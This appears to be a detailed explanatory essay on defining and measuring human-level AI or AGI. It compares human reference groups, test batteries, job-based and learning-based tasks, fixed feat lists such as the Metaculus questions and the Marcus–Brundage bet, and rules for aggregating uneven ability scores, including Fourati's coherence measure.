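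ARC Prize changed the reference group in its newer test, ARC-AGI-3, which measures how many actions a player needs to finish each level of an unfamiliar game. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard used to be the second-best human player on each level, at about the 82nd percentile in a typical panel of ten. It is now the median player, because one lucky choice early in a game could make the old standard almost unreachable. Together with a change to the maximum score per level, this raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and machines. Changing the reference group can therefore have very little effect, but measuring that effect requires data from human players.

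### Whether "human" is a meaningful standard

Yampolskiy takes the comparison with all humans to its limit and concludes that "human-level" and "general" are different properties. He argues as follows:

1. A system is general only if it can learn anything that any other system can learn.
2. Some things are learnable by machines but not by people. Existing programs can estimate a face from DNA or recover a password from the sound of typing, and no unaided person could learn to do either well.
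3. People are therefore not general.
4. A system restricted to the range of human abilities would be human-level but not general, and a truly general system would be superintelligent.

He borrows another example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon scrambled their order in infancy, LeCun argues, the child would never learn to see as well as other people, even though the signals would carry the same information.

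The distinction is sound, and it explains why a test built around human abilities can't establish generality in Yampolskiy's sense. His claim that AGI is the same as superintelligence is much less informative, because it follows from how he defines "general". Most people use the word to mean able to do a broad range of tasks, which humans obviously can. By his definition, no system that exists or that anyone has designed is general.

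He also compares machines with humanity "as a whole seen as a single agent". In 2020 he argued that a system combining all the narrow programs that existed then would outperform any one person on average across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as a whole. One person can't absorb everyone else's skills, whereas a machine can, at least in theory, combine the skills of many programs. This makes humanity as a whole a reasonable comparison for someone worried about a machine overpowering civilisation, but it is a poor one for deciding whether a system has human-level intelligence, because every individual person would fail.

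In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that there is no definite reference point for saying a system performs "at the level of a human". His reasons are that people differ in ability, culture, upbringing, education and access to tools, and that there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of time or equipment. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't define anything in a theory.

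He is right that "human-level" is meaningless by itself because people vary. But people's heights vary too, and "taller than the median Norwegian woman" still has a clear meaning. Similarly, "This system outperforms 50% of adults with a secondary education on these tasks, under these conditions" is either true or false, however much those adults differ. Majumdar makes the term AGI precise in the same way, by defining it relative to a stated set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a budget. He says that claims without these details are undefined, not false. Stating the comparison group can likewise help to give "human-level" a definite meaning.

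The comparison can be sociological and still useful, because an employer, a school or a regulator usually wants facts about groups of people. Variation in ability only affects how much the choice of group matters. Nearly everyone can recognise a cup equally well, so any group will give about the same verdict on that task. The verdict on translating Turkish depends almost entirely on which group is chosen, because people's ability to do it varies so much.

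Romero and colleagues share many of Majumdar's complaints but draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that many units began as conventions, including the metre, which its inventors derived from the distance between the North Pole and the equator. They propose measuring difficulty by the share of the world's population that would succeed. If p is that share, the difficulty level is −log_B(p), where B is a base they estimate separately for each ability. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. "Level 2 in reasoning" would then mean the same thing whichever test a system took.

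The value of p is the weak point, because nobody has tested a sample of the whole world. Romero and colleagues start from results of school surveys and other public tests, give a language model a description of the people who took them, and ask it to estimate how the world population would do. They checked the method by using subgroups' results to predict those of the full samples, and report low errors for the best version. This check supports extrapolation within the tested populations, but it is weaker evidence about people no survey reached, such as adults who never went to school.

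### How to measure a baseline

Choosing a comparison group achieves little unless someone tests suitable members of it. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found widespread faults in the human baselines used for AI: small samples of whoever was available, different test questions for people and models, and no reported uncertainty.

The sample has to resemble the group that the claim mentions. This went wrong with the hidden puzzles in the first version of ARC. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that only two people tested them, scoring 97% and 98%. When an OpenAI model scored 88% on a similar hidden set in 2024, Chollet and colleagues counted it as surpassing the "nominal human baseline", even though it had scored lower than both testers. *H-ARC* (2024) randomly assigned online participants to the public puzzles, about ten for each, and 98.8% of the puzzles were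 solved by at least one participant. This was a sounder basis for claims about ordinary people than a few AI researchers would have been, though the figure describes the combined results of a panel rather than a typical person's score. The San Diego study was larger and better controlled, but people who come to a test centre in one American city are not a representative sample of humanity.

The number of people to test depends on the precision required. If a share p of n people answer a question correctly, the margin of error is roughly 2√(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 60%, this is about 31 percentage points with 10 people, 10 points with 100, and 5 points with 400. Estimating high percentiles takes even more people. In a sample of 20, only two people are in the top tenth, so one unusual participant can change the estimated 90th percentile a lot. A claim about the 99th percentile would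 need many hundreds of people.

Bored participants make a machine look better than it is by lowering the human score it is compared with. *GAIN* (2026), a study of decisions at work in which following a rule may conflict with a goal, had seven workers judge each of its 1,200 scenarios. It also included dummy scenarios that told participants which answer to choose, to identify people who weren't reading. ARC Prize paid its ARC-AGI-2 participants $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The bonus rewards effort, but it also gives participants a reason to abandon a hard puzzle for an easier one, so the human average may understate what people could do with patience.

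The experts in an expert baseline must know the subject of each question they answer. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of how scientific experiments turn out, used a group of people, 74% of them with doctorates, and matched each person's field to the questions. Without this matching, a chemist's guesses about cell biology would count as expert performance. *TasteVal* went further and paid its 24 experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before they started.

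People and systems should also get the same instructions. The workers in *GAIN* read the same text as the models. The only difference was that the workers clicked a button where a model had to produce formatted output. ARC Prize gave people and AI systems the same information about ARC-AGI-3 and told neither that it was an ARC test. Burnell and colleagues would also give both the same worked examples, answer format and access to tools.

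Equal access to tools can change the reference group. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build and improve other AI systems, let its human participants use an AI coding assistant. *TasteVal* gave its experts an AI programmer but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. A system that loses to the people in *AppSci-Bench* has lost to people working with AI, and might still beat the same people working alone. Only two people attempted each *AppSci-Bench* task. The system did worse than the stronger of the two on most tasks, but neither the system nor the people were consistently ahead overall, so whether the system counts as human-level depends on whether the threshold is the better human attempt or the typical one.

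## Choosing the tasks

Once testers have chosen the people, they have to choose the tasks that the people and the system will do. Nobody can test every mental task, so every test relies on a sample to represent the rest. Researchers have drawn their samples from four sources: psychologists' tests of mental abilities, paid jobs, unfamiliar problems that the test-taker has to learn to solve on the spot, and short lists of feats agreed in advance.

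### Batteries of mental abilities

A battery is a set of tests that each measure a different ability. There are endless possible tasks, but many psychologists think that performance on them depends on a much smaller number of abilities. If so, a tester can use a battery that measures those abilities to predict performance on tasks that nobody has tested.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system whose mental skills are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over more than a century using factor analysis. A factor analyst collects many people's scores on many tests and looks for groups of tests on which the same people do well. If people who are good at mentally rotating shapes also tend to be good at mentally folding paper,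 a single underlying ability could explain both. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and those into narrow ones, such as scanning a maze for the way out.

Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

| Ability | Sample item |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread |
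| Reading and writing | Supply the letter missing from "do_r" |
| Mathematics | Count Janet's pens after she buys six more bags of nine |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Decide whether a shopper is likely to know that the crisps in a can are mouldy |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft novel seen yesterday |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible |
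| Visual processing | Find the flat pattern that can't fold into a cube |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds |

These items are only illustrations. The battery describes tasks and leaves graders to choose the best questions available at the time, so a developer can't pass just by training on the published examples. But two graders can then give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable.

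"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that its examples are all in English, that its knowledge questions cover only some subjects, and that other weights would also be defensible. The weights within each ability matter too. Planning is worth 1% of the total, the same as keeping a musical beat, while transcribing speech is worth 4%. A system that couldn't plan would lose fewer points than one that couldn't transcribe speech, so the score could mislead anyone using it to predict how well a system could run a project.

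Google DeepMind's 2026 framework also has ten headings, but different ones. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Unlike the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, the framework has headings for attention and metacognition but none for mathematics. Speed is worth a tenth of the score in that battery, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it partly depends on hardware and network connections. A system that gave perfect answers slowly would therefore lose marks in the battery but keep a perfect profile in the framework.

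Burnell and colleagues propose testing in three stages:

1. The system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in difficulty and format, and pass an independent check.
2. A large sample of adults attempts the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. The testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty, and present the ten results as a profile.

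The framework doesn't set a score that qualifies a system as AGI, but it describes three possible profiles. A system below the human median on at least one faculty is likely to struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They say that a system that lags behind people on any faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. This is a necessary condition for human-level intelligence, but they don't say which profile would be sufficient. In March 2026, they wrote that good tests were largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody could yet run the whole protocol.

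The OECD's AI Capability Indicators cover a wider range of abilities, with nine scales of five levels each. Seven are for language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition, vision, and the combination of knowledge, learning and memory. The other two are for physical abilities. On the manipulation scale, a level 1 robot moves boxes of cereal from positions that someone has taught it, a level 4 robot unloads a dishwasher, and a level 5 robot can help a person get dressed. A policymaker can understand these descriptions without knowing any test scores.

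However, the top level doesn't represent the same human standard on every scale. Level 5 in vision means seeing as well as people do. In creativity, level 4 matches the general population, and level 5 requires work as good as the world's best, such as an autobiography that becomes an international bestseller. Level 5 in language includes learning any language in real time from a small amount of data, which no human can do. No one alive would therefore meet a threshold of level 5 on all nine scales. The OECD's ratings of AI systems are also out of date because they are based on models from the time of GPT-4.

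#### Why tests made for people can mislead

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, explains that the main weakness of test batteries is that psychologists designed them to tell people apart, and so assumed that everyone taking them shares the basic features of human intelligence. Law examiners, for example, have little need to check whether candidates invent court cases, because human candidates rarely do. A language model could pass the examination and still invent cases at work.

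Factor analysis has the same problem. If people who can repeat a long string of digits also tend to reason well, the digit test provides some evidence about a person's reasoning. But a cheap computer can repeat a million digits and can't reason at all. The correlations behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory come from people, and testers can't assume they hold for machines.

Hendrycks and colleagues address part of this by testing directly for a common weakness of language models. In one item, the system must describe Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never happened. This approach works only for weaknesses testers already know about. Burnell and colleagues concede that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks, and recommend testing a system on the actual work before relying on it.

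Researchers also dispute whether psychology can supply a neutral list of abilities. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) point out that psychologists don't agree on what intelligence is, and argue that any definition of it reflects a view about which abilities are desirable. The differences between the three lists above support their argument. A battery can still be useful, but its designers should give a reason for including each ability beyond the fact that psychologists test for it.

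### Paid work

A tester who wants to know whether a system can do useful work can test it on that work directly instead of testing separate abilities. In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Machines pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the share of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson's lecture slides include jobs such as computer programmer, financial examiner, receptionist and housekeeping cleaner. He wanted general systems that could learn a job as a new employee does. Without that requirement, a thousand specialised machines could pass together even if none had anything like human intelligence.

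OpenAI's Charter also uses a work standard, requiring AGI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The word "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. In an economy with 60 cleaners who earn $20,000 a year and 40 programmers who earn $100,000, a system that outperforms every programmer but can't clean anything covers 40% of the jobs and 77% of the wages. It would meet the Charter's standard if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs.

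"Economically valuable" is also difficult to apply because the value of work changes. When machines do a task cheaply, its price usually falls and it becomes a smaller share of the economy. A system could automate task after task without ever covering "most" of the work that remained valuable. To avoid this, a definition can fix the list of jobs and wages at a particular date, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it tied its definition to human performance in 2025.

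Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the Charter's definition because it reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones. Hendrycks and colleagues add that money is a poor measure of generality. They cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. This objection is decisive against using profit as the measure, but weaker against the Charter, which refers to doing the work better than people, not earning money from it.

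#### From a list of jobs to a test

Researchers who want to test AI on work tasks usually start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, derived more than 6,000 tasks from it and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI output from experienced workers. The sample's size makes it hard to skew the result by choosing convenient examples. But the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt. A 70% success rate on those tasks therefore doesn't mean that the model can do 70% of anybody's job, and the omitted tasks may be the reason an employer needs a person.

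A list of tasks can also leave out the work that connects them. An office manager decides which task to do next, notices when two requests conflict, and remembers what a client said last month. This work is easy to miss when someone breaks a job into tasks, so a system that does every listed task well may still be unable to do the job.

#### Every task or every job

Surveys by AI Impacts show how much people's answers depend on whether they are asked about tasks or jobs. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers in October 2023 to forecast when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" and when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions excluded cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and told respondents to think about feasibility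 rather than adoption.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. Yet the 2023 forecasts put occupations 69 years later, and the other rounds of the survey also found large gaps.

| Year of survey | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
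| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey round. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate nearly two years of progress. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest that the order of the questions may have mattered. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. The first question also included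 an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which the second lacked.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the later date, but it contradicts the survey's wording. Respondents may have considered deployment anyway, since people often read "automation" as something that has happened rather than something that could happen.

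Even the form of the question changed the answers. Some respondents estimated the chance that machines would be better at every task by given years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Others were given probabilities and named the year they expected each to be reached, which implied a 50% chance within 17 years.

A narrower set of tasks produces even earlier dates, although the available comparison is rough. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. This definition excludes physical tasks and sets no condition on cost. Different people answered this survey, and they may have been more optimistic about AI, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the definition.

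### Learning something new

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can give a system almost any skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice, so the skill may reflect the developer's intelligence and not the system's. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. The full formula is long, but a simplified version shows how it works. For a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task, the task contributes

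GD / (P + E),

where GD is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met; P is the relevant knowledge that it started with; and E is the relevant experience that it needed. The system's intelligence is an average of these contributions over all the tasks in the chosen range.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. Both would get the same score on a test of skill. But if neither started with any relevant knowledge and each hand counts as one unit of experience, the first system's contribution is a million times larger.

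Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system. Chollet defines its terms by the length of the shortest computer program that would solve the task, and no general method can find that length. ARC therefore tries to hold P and E roughly constant:

- The puzzles require only knowledge that people acquire in early childhood, such as what an object is, how to count small numbers, and basic geometry.
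- Each puzzle provides just a few worked examples.
- Each has its own rule, so knowing the answer to one is of limited help with the next.
- The organisers keep some puzzles secret to prevent memorisation.

If everyone starts with similar knowledge and sees the same few examples, a higher score suggests more efficient learning.

Practice undermines this design. A developer can generate a huge number of similar puzzles and train a system on them, which raises E, but the final score doesn't measure how much practice the system had. This is one reason a score of 98% on the first version of ARC can't show how the system reached it. ARC Prize has responded with new versions, and ARC-AGI-3 measures some of the learning directly by counting a player's actions.

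It is harder to decide how to count what a system learned before the test. A large language model has processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The model looks very inefficient at almost everything if all of this text counts as experience, but it may look quite efficient if only the text relevant to the puzzle counts. A similar question arises about people, who bring to each puzzle the results of evolution and many years of seeing and handling objects. Two testers could accept Chollet's definition and still disagree widely about a system because they count earlier learning differently.

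Tests of learning also tend to be narrow. ARC consists of visual puzzles that measure abstract reasoning, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as part of only one of their ten abilities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that ARC does more good than harm. They see it as another benchmark that encourages researchers to chase the top score, a problem that media attention makes worse. Their complaint is about how people use the test, and it would apply to almost any well-known benchmark.

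Tasks that test learning are worth including in most thresholds, because no one can list in advance everything a system will have to do. But they can't replace the other tasks. Someone who learns quickly but knows no medicine isn't yet a doctor, and a hospital would have no use for a system like that.

### Fixed lists of feats

A fixed list specifies feats and how many of them a system must achieve. It is popular for forecasts and bets because everyone can see in advance what would settle the question.

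The forecasting site Metaculus hosts two widely quoted questions of this kind, one about the first "weakly general" AI and one about the first "general" AI. Each requires a single system to meet four conditions.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
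| Knowledge | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university admission test | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large multiple-choice examination |
| Reasoning | Score 90% on sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car with a robot |

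The system also has to be unified enough to explain, for example, how it solved a mathematics problem. This requirement prevents a developer from bundling four separate programs and calling them one system.

The ten tasks that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, chose for a bet are much harder. Marcus had drafted an earlier bet in response to Elon Musk's forecasts, under which AGI would have to meet three of five benchmarks, as Marcus (2022) explained in Fortune. The newer bet, which Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, requires eight out of ten:

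1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
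7. Write fiction and non-fiction books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage say that ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, two require experts, and four are near the limit of what the most capable people can do. A system must complete eight to pass, so it has to succeed at two or more of the hardest four. An ordinary adult would manage about four tasks, and an expert in both law and programming about six. Both bettors regard eight as strong evidence of general intelligence, which is reasonable. But failing would not be evidence that a system was below human level, since hardly any human could pass.

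*On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, quotes Marcus as saying around the launch of GPT-6 Astra that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This is only one side's assessment, since Marcus is a party to the bet and a panel of judges decides the outcome.

#### How one bad item can block a list

Anyone who writes a fixed list of tasks has to guess which ones will still make sense years later. The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, has been defunct since about 2020, so a system could meet the other three conditions for "weakly general" AI and still leave forecasters arguing over what would count as passing. The video game condition may go untested because someone has to spend time and money on an old game, and a company with a system that can write software has little commercial reason to do so. In either case, the question could stay open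 for years after AI had gained the ability it was meant to detect.

Errors in a test's answer key can also prevent a system from passing a list of tasks. If more than a tenth of the official answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly can't score 90%.

The risk that unusable items will block a list grows with the number of items and shrinks as more failures are allowed. Suppose each item independently has a 5% chance of becoming unusable. If every item is necessary, a list of four has a 19% chance of being blocked (1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19), and a list of ten has a 40% chance. If eight of the ten are enough, the list is blocked only if at least three items become unusable, which has about a 1% chance of happening.

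A system could pass under the eight-out-of-ten rule even if it could follow neither a film nor a novel, both of which most adults find easy.

Marcus and Brundage reduced the risk in two other ways. Their judges can count a task as achieved if it is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it. They also amended two items after publication. The mathematics item originally covered arbitrary proofs, some of which depend on other results that nobody has yet written in computer-checkable form. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited it to proofs that rely on material in existing libraries or a small amount of further reading. Such changes make a list more sensible, but they also let the people who make them influence the verdict. A bet between two opponents can limit this influence because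 both must agree to any change, whereas a company can amend its own list without an opponent's agreement.

### Whether to require physical tasks

The oldest proposals include physical tasks. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes a "coffee test", in which a robot must make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house, and a "robot college student test", in which a robot must attend university and earn a degree. Newer lists disagree on whether to include physical tasks. The OECD has two physical scales, Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under "generation", and Metaculus requires a robot for "general" AI but not for "weakly general" AI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. Marcus and Brundage left them out partly because they didn't want their bet to depend on unpredictable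 advances in hardware.

There is a strong case for leaving out physical tasks when the question is about intelligence. A robot that drops a cup may have planned every movement correctly but had a weak gripper. However, excluding everything physical also removes a great deal of thinking, such as judging how to carry a sofa round a corner. Testers can assess some of this thinking without a robot. For example, the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues includes a question about the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase.

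They could also check whether the robot's hardware is the problem by having people operate the same robot by remote control. If people can make coffee with it and the AI system can't, the hardware isn't what caused the system to fail. If people can't either, the test doesn't measure the system's intelligence.

When the question is about work, whether to include physical tasks depends on the purpose. A forecast of how many jobs machines could take over must include them, because jobs such as cleaning, nursing and building involve physical work. A firm that wants to automate its accounts department can ignore them. But leaving them out lowers the threshold, so anyone who does so should claim only "human-level at non-physical tasks".

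### A procedure for choosing

1. **Start from the decision that depends on the verdict.** A study of employment should use jobs. A developer looking for a system's weak points should use a battery. If the system will face situations that nobody can foresee, tests of learning deserve the most weight. A fixed list is best kept for bets and forecasts, where a clear ending matters more than a complete picture.

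2. **Define a large pool of tasks and draw from it at random.** If people pick the tasks by hand, they can favour the verdict they want, even unintentionally. Random sampling also allows a calculation. If a system passes all n tasks drawn, testers can be 95% confident that it would fail no more than about 3/n of the pool. That is 10% for 30 tasks and 1% for 300. Ten feats chosen by hand support no such conclusion, however impressive they are.

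3. **Decide about physical tasks before testing the system.** Someone who decides afterwards will know which choice produces which verdict.

4. **Try the tasks on the reference group.** This will expose unclear questions and wrong answers, which testers should remove. They should keep sound tasks that many people fail, because removing those would make the human baseline look better than it is.

5. **Keep the questions private and prepare replacements.** Each replacement should test the same ability and be about as hard for people as the original. The rules should also say who may retire an item and on what grounds, and the developer of the system under test should have no say in it.

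## Combining uneven results into one verdict

A battery of tests produces a list of scores that someone has to combine into a verdict. When the scores are uneven, two reasonable aggregation rules can give very different totals.

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues used their ten-ability battery to grade two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Each ability carries up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
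|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories. These scores are now dated. In August 2026, GPT-5 was still the latest model listed on the website of Hendrycks and colleagues.

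Five simple rules give these results:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 1 point for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% | 58% |
| Median of the ten scores | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Abilities at full marks | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The median here is the middle of the system's own scores and is unrelated to the median person. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. Raising the storage score from zero by one point therefore lifts the geometric mean from 0% to 49%, while adding a point to general knowledge instead would leave it at 0%. Either change would raise the arithmetic mean to 58%.

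GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability and much higher on several. But the minimum and the geometric mean are 0% for both models, so neither rule is much use for tracking progress while a model still scores zero on any ability.

### How far one ability can make up for another

The rules differ mainly in how far they let a strength offset a weakness. With the arithmetic mean, a point gained anywhere offsets a point lost anywhere else. The geometric mean works by proportion, so doubling one score offsets halving another, but nothing offsets a zero. The minimum is the lowest score, so higher scores elsewhere can't offset it.

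The other two rules each discard different information. GPT-5's median would stay the same even if its four lowest scores fell to zero. Counting only the abilities with full marks treats a 9 the same as a 0.

Letting a high score offset a low one only makes sense if the points are comparable. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that putting a legal score and a mathematics score on the same scale from zero to one doesn't show that an equal gain on each is an equal improvement. Equal weights don't solve this, because if systems differ widely in mathematics and hardly at all in reading, mathematics will largely determine their ranking.

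Even when scores in different areas are comparable, someone has to decide whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Reynolds accepts a weighted sum as a description but rejects it where the intended use makes certain failures unacceptable. For example, a legal research tool that cites a nonexistent case has failed, however good it is at mathematics.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of the problem by reserving the label AGI for a score of 100%. A system can average 100% only by getting full marks on everything, so the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all agree at that score. The choice among them affects how close GPT-5 appears to be to AGI, but not whether it qualifies. The choice would matter if the pass mark were lowered to 90%, because a system with no long-term memory could then pass on the arithmetic mean. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example,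 warning that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers make up for a model's missing long-term memory by giving it a very large working memory, so that it can reread a whole collection of code or documents each time. They think this is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. On their account, working memory can replace long-term memory for an afternoon's work but not for a month's, so no fixed rule for how much one ability offsets the other would be right for both.

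### Fourati's coherence measure

The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to one family, the generalised mean. For n scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, it is

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

The lower the exponent, the more a weak score pulls down the result. Take a system that scores 9 on one ability and 1 on another:

| Exponent p | Name | Result for 9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
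| 1 | arithmetic mean | 5 |
| approaching 0 | geometric mean | 3 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 1.8 |
| approaching −∞ | minimum | 1 |

A system that scored 5 on both would get 5 from every rule in the table.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses this family to avoid committing to a single rule. His calculation has three steps:

1. Express each score as a fraction of full marks, and replace any zero with one millionth. Without this floor, a negative exponent would require dividing by zero.
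2. Calculate the generalised mean for exponents from −1 to 1.
3. Average the results over that range. This is the area under the curve of results, divided by the width of the range.

For GPT-5, Fourati reports 58% at an exponent of 1, 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0, and about 0% at both −0.5 and −1. We can roughly reproduce the third step from these five points. Counting the two end points at half weight gives (29 + 50 + 16 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 24%, which matches his published result. GPT-4 gets 7%. The 58% he used for GPT-5 is an earlier total, one point above the current figure, but this makes little difference.

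The floor makes a much larger difference. The geometric mean of GPT-5's scores is zero, and Fourati gets 16% only because he replaced the zero score with a millionth. A floor of one thousandth gives a geometric mean of about 31% and a coherence score of about 29%, and a floor of one hundredth gives a coherence score of about 36%. Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect, but the battery is scored in whole points out of ten, which is too coarse to distinguish a millionth from a hundredth. The 24% figure is therefore much less precise than it looks.

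He also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% on storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean is only three points higher, at 61%, but his formula gives it a coherence score of about 55%, more than twice GPT-5's. Anyone who saw only the coherence scores would think the successor had improved in every area.

Fourati applied the same method to 17 published test results for later models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67%, not far below its arithmetic mean of 72%, because none of its scores was close to zero. This 67% isn't comparable with GPT-5's 24%, because the 17 tests include contest mathematics on which most people would score zero, and none of them tests lasting memory. Fourati warns that a total covers only the abilities tested, so it can't show how far a system has come towards AGI if the tests omit essential abilities.

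### Whether imbalance deserves a penalty

Fourati argues for penalising imbalance because human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs lasting storage. He also points out that people with extreme deficits often struggle in daily life, and that the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole. He adds that his scores match results on hard reasoning tests more closely than the arithmetic mean does. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

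The comparison with other tests is weak because a percentage depends on how hard the questions are. Scores of 24% on one scale and 18% on another may be similar only by chance. If ARC Prize had chosen easier puzzles, the arithmetic mean could have been the closer match.

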